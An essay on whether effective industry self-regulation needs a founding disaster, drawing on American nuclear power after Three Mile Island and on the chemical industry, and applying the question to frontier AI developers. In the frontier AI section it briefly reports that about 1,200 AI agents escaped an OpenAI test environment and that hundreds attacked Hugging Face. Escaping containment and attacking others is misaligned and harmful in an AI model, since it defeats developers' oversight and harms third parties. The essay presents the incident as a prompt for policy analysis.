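# Does effective industry self-regulation need a founding disaster? The historical record and frontier AI

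## What industry self-regulation is and what counts as substantive

Industry self-regulation means rules that the firms in an industry set for themselves and apply to one another, with or without state backing. Its two best-known cases followed major accidents. American nuclear utilities founded their own safety inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island that year. American chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care code in 1989, five years after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A founding disaster is an accident or scandal after which an industry creates or transforms its self-regulation. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the practical question of whether an industry needs such a disaster before it will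 seriously regulate itself.

### Between a private code and a public regulator

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by the management scholars King and Lenox, describes companies that join together under a standard code of conduct, either to avoid a common threat or to provide a common good. A company that writes a strict policy for itself has not regulated its industry, because the policy binds no other company. The safety frameworks that AI developers publish, which tie safeguards to the dangerous capabilities their models reach, are single-company policies of this kind.

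An essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, places collective forms of self-regulation on a spectrum from professional ethics, through technical standards, to private bodies with enforcement powers from Congress. Its example of such a body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organization that polices American brokers under the oversight of a government commission.

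In other schemes, the state does more of the work than it does with FINRA. It may order every firm to write its own safety rules and then check that the firm follows them. The article *Management-Based Regulation* lists older names for this approach, including "enforced self-regulation" and "mandated self-regulation". In *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation*, Coglianese and Mendelson distinguish self-regulation from meta-regulation, in which officials push firms to regulate themselves. Despite their names, these schemes fall outside the definition because the firms answer to an official rather than to one another.

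A voluntary programme is a scheme that firms are free to join or leave, whether an industry, a government or a third party runs it. Many involve no policing. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) makes this point about a White House order under which AI developers may give officials limited access to new models shortly before release. Such a review lets developers and officials share information, but accountability also requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation. The distinction is valid, although BBB National Programs runs self-regulatory schemes itself and has an interest in drawing it.

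### Why rivals would police one another

Companies do not normally spend money to make their competitors behave. When they do, the usual explanation is that they share a reputation, because the public judges all the firms in an industry by the worst of them. Barnett and King argue in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this happens because outsiders cannot see how carefully each company runs its plants, so when one company's plant explodes, they think worse of all the others.

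Investors also penalize companies for their rivals' failures. In a 1985 study that Barnett and King cite, Jarrell and Peltzman found that a drug recall by one company took 1 percent off the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company recalling them. Barnett and King studied 735 firms with chemical operations and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. For each accident, they measured how far the other firms' shares had moved from their expected value by the fifth day. The harm to these other firms grew after Bhopal and shrank once the industry had set up Responsible Care.

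A comparison of periods within one industry is coarse, since anything else that changed in chemicals around 1990 would leave its mark on the same numbers. But Barnett and King also found signs that the programme reduced the damage from accidents at member firms in particular, and a general change of mood among investors would not easily produce that. If they are right, a disaster raises the price that each firm pays for its rivals' later mistakes. INPO's founding chairman put it this way after Three Mile Island: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." (A licensee is a company with a permit to run a reactor.)

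The other motive is the threat that the state will impose costlier rules if the industry does not act. This overlaps with shared reputation, because officials also find it easier to treat an industry as a block. When the US government could not work out which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up. Nash, in a National Academies volume, finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government see as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. A bad reputation therefore seems to come before the codes, and an industry can acquire one slowly as well as through a disaster.

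### Why the effort tends to fail

A firm that spends nothing on safety still benefits from the good reputation that its rivals' spending earns. This is free riding, and if enough firms do it, the careful ones stop spending too. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a post in which OpenAI argued that common standards would keep developers who put safety first from losing ground commercially to those who do not.

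Free riding is worst in large industries. King and Lenox draw here on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a large group needs penalties to keep its members cooperating, while a small one may manage without them if one or two members value the common good enough to contribute more than their share. Du Pont had so much at stake in the reputation of chemicals that joining Responsible Care made sense whatever smaller firms did. Frontier AI has few firms, which by Olson's argument should make self-regulation easier.

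Some firms join a self-regulation scheme, take the credit and change nothing, which is worse than staying out. A common code can make this easier because it makes companies look alike, when their different responses to public pressure would otherwise have revealed something about them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that organisations with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate. Self-regulation therefore does least for the firms that most need it, and Short and Toffel conclude that it cannot replace deterrent enforcement.

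Trade associations have few ways to punish members who cheat. They can embarrass a laggard in front of its peers or expel it, but a member that finds the rules too costly can leave anyway. Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, rules out many other penalties, because a fine imposed by rivals is hard to distinguish from one a cartel uses to keep its members in line.

AI developers have already run into this limit. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development at the possible expense of paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. Andrew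 Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the bid "moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

That reassurance covers some agreements better than others. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 federal policy statement that treats sharing technical cyber threats as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but notes that the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could read an agreement to slow down as a pact among competitors to restrict output. Developers can therefore share information about vulnerabilities fairly safely, but they run the greatest legal risk if they agree to hold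 a product back, which is also the sort of rule that would require them to give something up.

Industries that get round these obstacles usually rely on outside pressure. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often bring in third parties to check compliance.

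### Four tests

Self-regulation is substantive if it passes four tests.

1. Demands beyond existing practice: firms must do more than they would do anyway. Under Responsible Care's pollution code companies had to keep reducing waste, but by no stated amount, so a drive to save office paper could have satisfied it.
2. Inspection: someone other than the firm checks. American film studios leave the rating of films to a board that King and Lenox describe as wholly independent.
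3. Sanctions: a breach costs the firm something. INPO had twice by 2000 passed its own findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.
4. Measured results: the harm in question falls by more than it would have done otherwise. King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of chemical firms inside and outside Responsible Care and found that members improved no faster.

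The demands test is the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what firms would have done without the scheme. It also matters who wrote the rules. The evidence review in the UK government's *Designing self- and co-regulation initiatives* finds that firms bring useful expertise to a programme's design, but that giving them too much influence risks lowering standards.

In the chemical industry, only fewer accidents or less pollution would count as results under the fourth test. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish run out of fish, whereas a chemical company that pollutes suffers only to the extent that its reputation does. Its trade association can therefore protect it by working on public opinion and leaving the pollution alone. This may be why Responsible Care helped shareholders, by reducing the damage that one firm's accident did to other firms' share prices, even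 though its members cut pollution no faster than non-members.

### Three strengths of one claim

People who say that serious self-regulation takes a disaster may mean that a disaster is necessary, that it is sufficient, or merely that it helps.

A single industry that passed the four tests without a disaster would refute the claim that one is necessary. A 1996 study by Ingram and Inman, which Barnett and King summarise, describes a possible example. Without a prior disaster, hotel owners at Niagara Falls who faced the prospect of damage to the scenery formed an institution that limited development, and nearby hotels became more likely to survive. But hotel owners can easily see damage to scenery, whereas outsiders can't easily see that a reactor is badly run, so a defender of the claim could narrow it to industries where the danger is hidden from outsiders. The cases that would weaken this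 narrower claim come from hazardous and technical industries.

If a disaster is sufficient, an industry that suffers one will go on to regulate itself substantively. An industry that did nothing after a disaster, or set up a scheme that failed the tests, would be evidence against this. A reader could reject the claim that a disaster is sufficient and still accept that one is necessary, or the reverse.

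A single counterexample cannot refute the modest version of the claim, that a disaster makes substantive self-regulation more likely or quicker to arrive. Refuting it would require comparing industries with a similar number of firms, similar hazards and a similar threat of regulation, and finding that those with a disaster behind them did no better than those without. INPO and Responsible Care are not enough for that comparison because both followed a disaster. It also requires industries that had no founding disaster, and disasters that did not lead to self-regulation.

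Defining a "founding disaster" as whatever accident came before a reform would also give every reform one, because every industry has accidents. A fair test has to identify the disasters first, by the deaths and losses or by how people in the industry spoke of them at the time, and then look at what followed. Barnett and King warn that earlier researchers made a similar mistake when they looked at an institution and inferred the problem it must have solved, without checking conditions before and after.

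### Frontier AI developers, and three views

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. It calls industry self-regulation an important first step that is unlikely to be enough. The developers began writing rules for themselves before any accident on the scale of Bhopal. Then, in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight call this a wake-up call for the industry, the same words a Dow Chemical vice president used about Bhopal. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body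 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), so at least one large developer could free ride. If effective self-regulation requires a disaster, governments that leave safety to such a body are in effect waiting for one; otherwise, they can look for whatever made self-regulation effective in other industries and try to supply it.

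One view is that effective self-regulation needs a disaster, because nothing less convinces rivals that an accident at one company can hurt them all. Another is that other conditions make self-regulation work, and disasters tend to accompany them. King and Lenox give this second view some support. They note that INPO covered a small number of companies, that government regulation had already reduced competition among them, and that a federal regulator was ready to punish them. Studying an industry that had all of these advantages but no accident would be a way to test the two views against each other.

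The remaining view is that an expected catastrophe can replace a past one, because firms that foresee an accident clearly enough will act as though it had happened. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, citing both what AI systems might soon do and what OpenAI's agents had done in July. A clean test of this view would need firms that accepted costly rules because of a forecast alone.

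## The view that disaster is needed: nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The best evidence that an industry needs a disaster before it will seriously regulate itself comes from American nuclear power. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees describes an industry that ran its plants poorly until the accident at Three Mile Island prompted it to act. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) then did much to make plants safer, and Rees concludes that self-regulation can be remarkably effective, contrary to conventional wisdom. He calls the arrangement "communitarian regulation", in which companies hold one another to shared standards as members of a community do.

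The case is useful for studying what the accident changed because the same companies ran much the same reactors before it, in 1978, and after it, in 1980.

### From the accident to INPO

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was running at about full power when a pump problem triggered an automatic shutdown, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water when it had too little, and cut back the emergency supply. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that part of the core melted, some radiation escaped, and the damage, clean-up and lawsuits cost billions of dollars.

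The accident did far more harm to the industry than to people living nearby. In 2003 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims of 2,000 people because they had no evidence of a radiation dose large enough to make them ill. But the utilities (the electricity companies that owned the reactors) feared for their business. In the autumn after the accident, Selby, the head of a Michigan utility, said in a speech titled *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events* that nuclear power "was on trial, probably for its life". Three Mile Island therefore counts as a disaster by its cost and by how people in the industry spoke of it, though not by its deaths.

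The utilities moved quickly, and in April eight senior executives formed a committee to direct the industry's response. Another committee, under a trade association, recommended a permanent institute to address how utilities ran their plants. Four industry groups announced the institute on 28 June, three months after the accident. Mattson (1979), in *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives on Establishment of an Institute*, told the heads of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that the organizers wanted a staff of about 200 and hoped to open by January 1980. They still had to persuade some 250 chief executives.

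President Carter had meanwhile appointed a commission chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, issued at the end of October, called on the industry to change its attitude to safety dramatically. The commissioners argued that meeting the government's rules did not guarantee safety, so the industry also had to set and police its own standards of excellence. They asked for independent evaluations of every plant, a system for collecting and sharing operating experience, and a separate safety group in each company that reported to senior management. They suggested that the "recently created" INPO might carry out the evaluations.

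The World Association of Nuclear Operators' history page, *our history*, gives December 1979 as INPO's formal founding and presents it as a response to the commission. The dates don't quite fit that account, since the utilities had announced the institute four months before the commission reported. This supports the view that disaster is needed, because the accident moved the utilities to act before anyone in government had told them what to do. It does not show that they acted without regard to government, since they knew a presidential commission was at work and had good reason to show it that they were already responding.

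By the end of 1980, every American utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined. (The first company developing an advanced reactor joined only decades later, as ANS's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* reports.)

### The warnings that changed little

The nuclear industry had a serious accident before Three Mile Island. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam around electrical cables. The fire burned for hours, destroyed more than 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems. Operators kept the reactor cool by improvising with other pumps. The NRC later wrote stricter fire rules, but the utilities did not create a shared body to inspect their plants.

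A closer warning came in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. As later happened at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. They noticed the open valve in time, and the reactor was running at low power. The lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. According to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, Three Mile Island's owner later sought four billion dollars from the NRC, claiming that the regulator had caused its loss by failing to pass on the news. The claim was self-serving, but it shows that the utility expected to hear about the fault from the regulator rather than from the company that had experienced it.

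Before 1979, the industry treated compliance as the goal. The Kemeny Commission found that the volume of federal rules tended to focus the industry on meeting them. If the NRC labelled a safety problem "generic", meaning common to many plants, no single plant had to solve it before getting a licence. The result was clearest in training. Time's *Energy* reported that the operator training programme at Three Mile Island met the NRC's standards, but that the Kemeny Commission thought those standards "shallow".

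Browns Ferry and Davis-Besse are the strongest evidence that the industry needed a disaster. Engineers could have learned most of what they needed to know about common failures and confused operators from either event, but neither made chief executives fear for their companies. Three Mile Island did, after many thousands of people fled their homes and national television covered the accident for days.

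Still, two warnings in four years are not many. Utilities might have built something like INPO by 1990 without a meltdown, though we can't test this. The comparison does at least show that knowing about a hazard was not enough to make this industry organize against it.

### How INPO works

INPO cannot fine a utility or close a reactor. It relies on inspecting plants closely and making sure the right people hear about the results.

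INPO evaluates each plant about once every two years. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies' plants spends two weeks watching the crews and reviewing the plant's data, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The team reports strengths and areas for improvement, and the plant's managers reply in writing with what they will do. The evaluators judge the plant against INPO's performance objectives, which aim at excellence rather than the legal minimum. About 13,000 people had taken part in these reviews when INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, spoke to World Nuclear News for *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. He said the visitors also take better methods back to their own plants.

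In the 1980s, INPO gave each plant an overall rating from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and its evaluators presented their findings to the utility's chief executive in person. After a bad rating, INPO held the next evaluation sooner and added a "progress check" in between. INPO's president also read out the ratings at a meeting of the member companies' chief executives, so an executive whose plant had done badly heard its rating in front of peers whose own businesses it endangered.

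INPO also accredits training. A plant must show every four years that its programmes still meet the standard, according to NEI's *40 Years After Three Mile Island, Nuclear Plants Are Among the Safest*. Between 1979 and 1989, the industry's training staff grew eightfold, while the number of operating plants grew by two thirds. Utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. David and colleagues, who collected these figures, credit both INPO and NRC directives for the change. INPO also circulates reports of equipment failures and mistakes among its members, a service that Three Mile Island's operators lacked after Davis-Besse.

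All this costs money, and a utility that dislikes the results could in principle resign. The founders considered this from the start. Mattson noted in August 1979 that a committee was working on a mutual insurance plan for the extraordinary costs of a future accident, and that the organizers expected to require INPO membership for joining the plan. Selby said openly that participation in INPO would be voluntary, but that the insurance would give everyone enough incentive to join.

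The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), is a mutual owned by the utilities it insures, so they share the bill when one of them has an accident. As a condition of insuring Philadelphia Electric, NEIL required that INPO send it every evaluation of the company's reactors. A poor rating could therefore cost the company money, and leaving INPO would be expensive. Trade associations usually have neither means of pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) proposes a specialized mutual insurer for AI developers.

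The NRC's legal powers reinforce INPO's evaluations. The NRC can fine a utility, refuse it a licence or order it to stop a reactor, and a utility that ignores INPO has to expect that the NRC will find the same problems. INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant staff will speak openly to the evaluators, so the public, which bears much of the risk, cannot check how strict the evaluators are.

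### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors run by Philadelphia Electric, is one of the few cases where outsiders can see INPO at work. In January 1988 Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote a confidential 12-page history of the plant's troubles for a committee of the company's board. Austin, the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988), and it became a public record.

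INPO's evaluators had found in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining, and had told the chief executive. They came back early, in December 1985, and gave the plant the lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". When the company's managers reacted defensively, he wrote again, and he met the chief executive privately in April 1986. The NRC added to the pressure that June by fining the company $200,000 for a string of operator errors. In the autumn of 1986 INPO saw some improvement and raised the plant's rating to 4.

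Less than five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The company's investigation then produced allegations against almost every control room operator, which included sleeping, inattention, playing video games and holding rubber-band fights. One witness said that everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion.

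Neither INPO nor the NRC's inspectors had uncovered this. The company had hired engineers from General Electric to improve conduct in the control room, and the operators resented them. The engineers complained to the company's managers without result, then went to the NRC.

Up to this point, INPO's record at Peach Bottom was poor. It had understood the plant's problems early, repeated its warnings for more than two years and used every private channel available, but little had changed. It had even raised the plant's rating shortly before the scandal broke.

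INPO's pressure worked better once the reactors were idle. The company's recovery plan mainly blamed the operators. In August 1987, Pate told a board committee that the company's basic approach to managing its reactors had not changed and that improvements under the plan were unlikely to last. INPO gave the plant the lowest rating again in September. When INPO's team presented further findings in October, the chief executive asked why the team was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

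Pate's letter of 11 January 1988 went over the chief executive's head. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", blamed the corporate leadership for it, and observed that the company had punished people at the plant but apparently nobody at headquarters. He also asked the company to give copies to its insurer, NEIL, to the other utilities that owned shares in Peach Bottom, and to the chairman of its regulator, the NRC.

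The leadership changed within three months. Austin resigned on 3 February, five days after forwarding the letter, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that on 7 March the company named a new president and announced that its chief executive, James Everett, would retire in April. The company kept Everett on its board, though, as chairman of the executive committee. His successor told NRC officials that the shutdown order had been necessary.

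Few industry bodies can claim to have helped push out the top management of a member company. But INPO did so only after the NRC had closed the plant, and Philadelphia Electric had gone more than nine months without its output by the time Pate wrote to the board. INPO blamed headquarters, as had the NRC's commissioners, who had already rejected the company's claim that the trouble lay mainly at the plant. INPO added a detailed indictment from people who ran reactors themselves and wanted nuclear power to succeed, which a board would have found hard to dismiss as the work of hostile officials.

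### Whether the plants became safer

The industry's safety record improved substantially. The NRC counted about 530 unplanned reactor shutdowns in 1985 and just over a tenth as many in 2007. Over roughly the same period, plant workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its earlier level, and plants had to activate their safety systems about a tenth as often.

Unplanned shutdowns are a reasonable measure of safety. Most of them begin with a scram, the sudden insertion of control rods that stops the nuclear reaction. A scram at high power puts heavy stress on equipment, and something else may then break. But simple counts can mislead, because plants spent more time out of service after 1979, and a reactor that isn't running can't have an unplanned shutdown.

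David and colleagues studied how long reactors ran between outages, using 5,349 runs at 47 plants that were operating before 1976. In their model, the baseline risk of an unplanned outage changes with the number of days since the reactor restarted. The model multiplies this risk by a factor for each plant in each period, and adjusts for the time since refuelling and the length of the previous outage. The average run lasted 26 days in 1976–79, 33 days in 1980–85 and 53 days in 1986–91. The share of outages that began with an operator's error fell from 9.9 to 4.8 percent.

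After the adjustments, most of the fall in risk came after 1985, and it was concentrated in the plants that had been worst before the accident. Most plants with average or good records showed no significant improvement.

Both findings fit Rees's account fairly well. INPO needed time to grow, and by 1985 it had more than 400 employees and a budget of $44 million. A system that shames the worst performers should also improve them the most. Chance probably explains some of the pattern, since plants that have had an unusually bad few years tend to look better afterwards anyway. But it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the average run across all 47 plants doubled in length.

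Output took much longer to improve. A plant's capacity factor is its output as a percentage of what it would produce running at full power all year. According to the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992), American plants averaged 65 percent in 1988, 63 percent in 1989 and 68 percent in 1990, although other performance indicators had improved significantly. Of the 22 worst plants in OECD countries, 12 were American. By the 2000s the American average was around 90 percent. INPO's first decade therefore coincided with fewer emergencies but not with higher output, and whatever raised output came later.

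### Other explanations for the record

Deregulation of electricity markets is a likely cause of the later rise in output. From the late 1990s, many states stopped fixing the price of power at the plant, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, associate these changes with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mostly because outages became shorter. Independent producers had more reason to keep outages short because they lost revenue whenever a reactor was idle, while regulated utilities could usually pass their costs on to customers.

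Some people had feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared plants that were sold with plants that were not and found that safety improved after the sales, with fewer fires, sudden power changes and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers. The size of the effect is in doubt because Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected problems in the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller and less significant effect.

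The sales cannot explain the improvement that David and colleagues measured, because it was over by 1991. But they do cast some doubt on the idea that only the memory of an accident makes owners careful. INPO inspected both the sold and the unsold plants that Hausman compared, and the owners of both had the same accident to remember, so if the sold plants did become safer, financial incentives are the likely reason. Hausman thinks that owners took more care because an unsafe plant risked a long and costly shutdown, and that this incentive depended on a strong regulator with the power to impose one.

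Federal regulation is a more serious rival to Rees's account, because it changed when INPO appeared. In the year after the accident, the NRC adopted an action plan that required better training and redesigned control rooms. The NRC also inspected plants more often and demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events, and in the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years. From 1988 it required utilities to systematically assess what could go wrong at each plant and how likely it was. Research described in UCLA Anderson Review found that these assessments made plants safer.

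Economists who study the period tend to emphasize the regulator's role over the industry's. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment in which the NRC's supervision suddenly and permanently intensified. David and colleagues write of "NRC-led efforts" to improve safety, even though they describe INPO's work at length. Wolak and Taylor give INPO more credit, counting its monitoring and strong incentives among the reasons nuclear power has managed risk relatively well.

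No statistical method can separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, because every utility belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC. Rees can fairly reply that federal rules had existed before 1979 and had produced an industry that gave its operators only shallow training. But the NRC was a much tougher regulator in 1987 than in 1977, so comparing the two periods does not isolate INPO's effect either. Peach Bottom is probably better evidence, since the company acted on INPO's warnings only after the NRC had closed the plant.

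The accident produced both INPO and the tougher NRC, so someone who claims that a disaster is needed can credit either one. The question of credit matters much more to anyone who hopes that an industry can regulate itself without outside help. INPO passes the four tests of substantive self-regulation, but two of its sanctions, the insurance and the shutdown order, came from outside the organization.

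### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear operators have founded a safety body after a catastrophe two more times. After the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. It reviews plants in much the same way as INPO and now has more than 120 members with over 430 reactors between them. INPO was effective in large part because it was backed by a regulator that could close a plant, but no world regulator backs WANO in this way.

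After the March 2011 tsunami and three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, Japan's utilities set up the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute in 2012 and modelled it on INPO.

These cases repeat the pattern, but they are not independent evidence for it, because by 1989 everyone in the industry knew about INPO, and copying an institution is much easier than inventing one. Fukushima is also a weaker example because the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, already belonged to the world association, and Japan had set up its own peer-review body in 2005, after a scandal over falsified inspection records and a fatal steam leak. Those shocks, though less severe than a meltdown, were enough to get Japanese utilities to review one another's plants, but not to get Tokyo Electric to build for a tsunami as large as the one that came.

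## The view that disaster is a marker for other causes

The American, international and Japanese nuclear safety bodies were all formed after accidents, but people who study self-regulation chose these cases because a safety body resulted. Accidents that produced no such body get less study. Disasters may therefore do little by themselves, and may merely tend to happen in industries that have other reasons to organize.

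### Choosing cases by how they ended

Social scientists call this mistake selection on the outcome. Geddes (1990) illustrates it in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* with research on economic growth. Scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries had grown so fast usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had kept their unions weak, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for repression and compared the scores with their growth between 1960 and 1982. In East Asia, differences in repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world, slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as often as fast-growing ones. Differences in repression accounted for 7 percent of the variation in that larger group, and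 the relationship was slightly negative.

Someone who studies only the successes, Geddes argues, collects half the information needed. For self-regulation, the full information would fill four cells:

| | Substantive self-regulation | No substantive self-regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Disaster** | Nuclear power after Three Mile Island | Industries that had a disaster and did little |
| **No disaster** | Industries that organized without one | Industries that had neither |

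The usual argument rests on a list of industries that regulate themselves well, each with a disaster in its past. Unless we also count the industries that don't regulate themselves well, we can't work out how often a disaster leads to effective self-regulation, or whether industries without a disaster do any worse.

This isn't always a fault. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, points out that collecting successes is the right way to test whether something is necessary. If serious self-regulation requires a disaster, then every industry that regulates itself seriously must have had one, and industries that failed to organize are irrelevant. They become relevant when someone claims that a disaster is sufficient for self-regulation or makes it more likely.

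An event can make an outcome more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it, as a dispute about revolutions shows. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that foreign military threats help to bring about social revolutions. Geddes tested this on nine Latin American countries. She found seven defeats in war that no revolution followed within 20 years, two revolutions without a defeat, and one revolution after a defeat, and she concluded that the theory did badly. But Sekhon pointed out in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) that she had not compared the rates. One defeat in eight had led to a revolution, compared with about one in 18 of the 20-year periods without a defeat, even on a count that favoured Geddes. Her cases showed that defeat was neither necessary nor sufficient for revolution, but they were consistent with defeat making revolution more likely. Sekhon did not claim that the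 difference was statistically significant, and with only three revolutions it could easily be chance.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 40 hazardous industries. Of these, 36 have had a disaster, and 5 regulate themselves well. All 5 are among the 36. (These numbers are invented, since nobody appears to have made the real count.)

A record of five out of five sounds impressive. But suppose that disasters have no effect, so that the 5 good self-regulators are in effect a random draw from the 40. The chance that all of them come from the 36 is the number of ways to choose 5 industries from 36, divided by the number of ways to choose 5 from 40:

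(36 choose 5) / (40 choose 5) = 376,992 / 658,008 ≈ 0.57

So a perfect record would turn up about 57 percent of the time even if disasters had no effect, because nearly every industry in the example has had a disaster. Sekhon illustrates the same point with an example from John Stuart Mill. West winds blow about twice as often as east winds in England, so rain would fall about twice as often with a west wind even if wind direction had no effect on rain.

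The five cases are some evidence that a disaster is necessary. A reader who began by thinking a disaster equally likely to be necessary or irrelevant should now put the probability that it is necessary at about 64 percent. Dion gives a general version of this calculation. If the supposed condition would be present half the time anyway, five cases in a row are enough to reach 95 percent confidence that it is necessary. If it would be present 90 percent of the time anyway, reaching that confidence takes 29 cases according to his table (28 by direct calculation), and fewer industries than that have anything like INPO.

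More cases of successful self-regulation would therefore add evidence only slowly. With 36 of the 40 industries having suffered a disaster, at least 21 industries would have to regulate themselves well, all of them among the 36, before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual 5 percent standard. Industries that have escaped disaster are much more informative. If only 20 of the 40 had suffered one, and all 5 good self-regulators were among those 20, the probability of this result by chance would be 2.4 percent.

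The 4 industries without a disaster also deserve more attention than the 36 with one. If one of the 5 successes turned out to be among those 4, the success rate would be 25 percent without a disaster and 11 percent with one. That would refute the claim that a disaster is necessary and cast doubt on the claim that it helps.

The comparison should include only industries that could plausibly have a disaster, whether or not they have had one. Adding 60 safe trades, such as florists and piano makers, with no disasters and no serious self-regulation, would lower the probability of the same result by chance from 57 percent to 0.5 percent. But this would mostly show that dangerous industries have more reason than safe ones to regulate themselves. Collier and Mahoney observe in *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996) that arguments over selection bias often stem from disagreement about the proper frame of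 comparison.

### What else the successes had in common

The florist example raises a different problem, called confounding. Danger makes an industry more likely both to have a disaster and to regulate itself, so the two would tend to occur together even if neither caused the other. Sekhon suggests state weakness as a confounder for revolutions, because weak states may be more likely both to face attack from abroad and to collapse from within.

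A credible threat of regulation is an obvious candidate for the underlying cause. Dangerous industries worry officials before anything goes badly wrong, which gives firms a reason to act before legislators do. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, attributes two decades of growth in environmental programmes to tightening regulation and rising activism, both of which built up gradually. Even without an accident, an industry can face a high risk of government regulation and likely pressure from activists across borders, and its companies can depend on their reputation. These are among the conditions that most favour self-regulation, according to *A Public Role for the Private Sector*.

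The same book adds weak competition and assets that have little use elsewhere. A nuclear utility fits this description well, since it cannot put a reactor to another use and so cannot escape the industry's troubles. Self-regulation is also easier when the firms are few and similar, because one set of rules suits them all and engineers from one company can judge another's plant. Industries built around a few very large plants may also be the ones where a single failure is catastrophic. If so, the industry's structure would help explain both the disaster and the response.

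A shared insurer or customer can make a voluntary scheme nearly compulsory. An insurer that covers every firm can refuse to cover those that stay out, as the nuclear utilities' own insurer could, and a dominant customer can refuse to buy from them. The law sometimes creates the demand for insurance. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that nuclear liability regimes often hold the operator liable and require insurance or a government indemnity.

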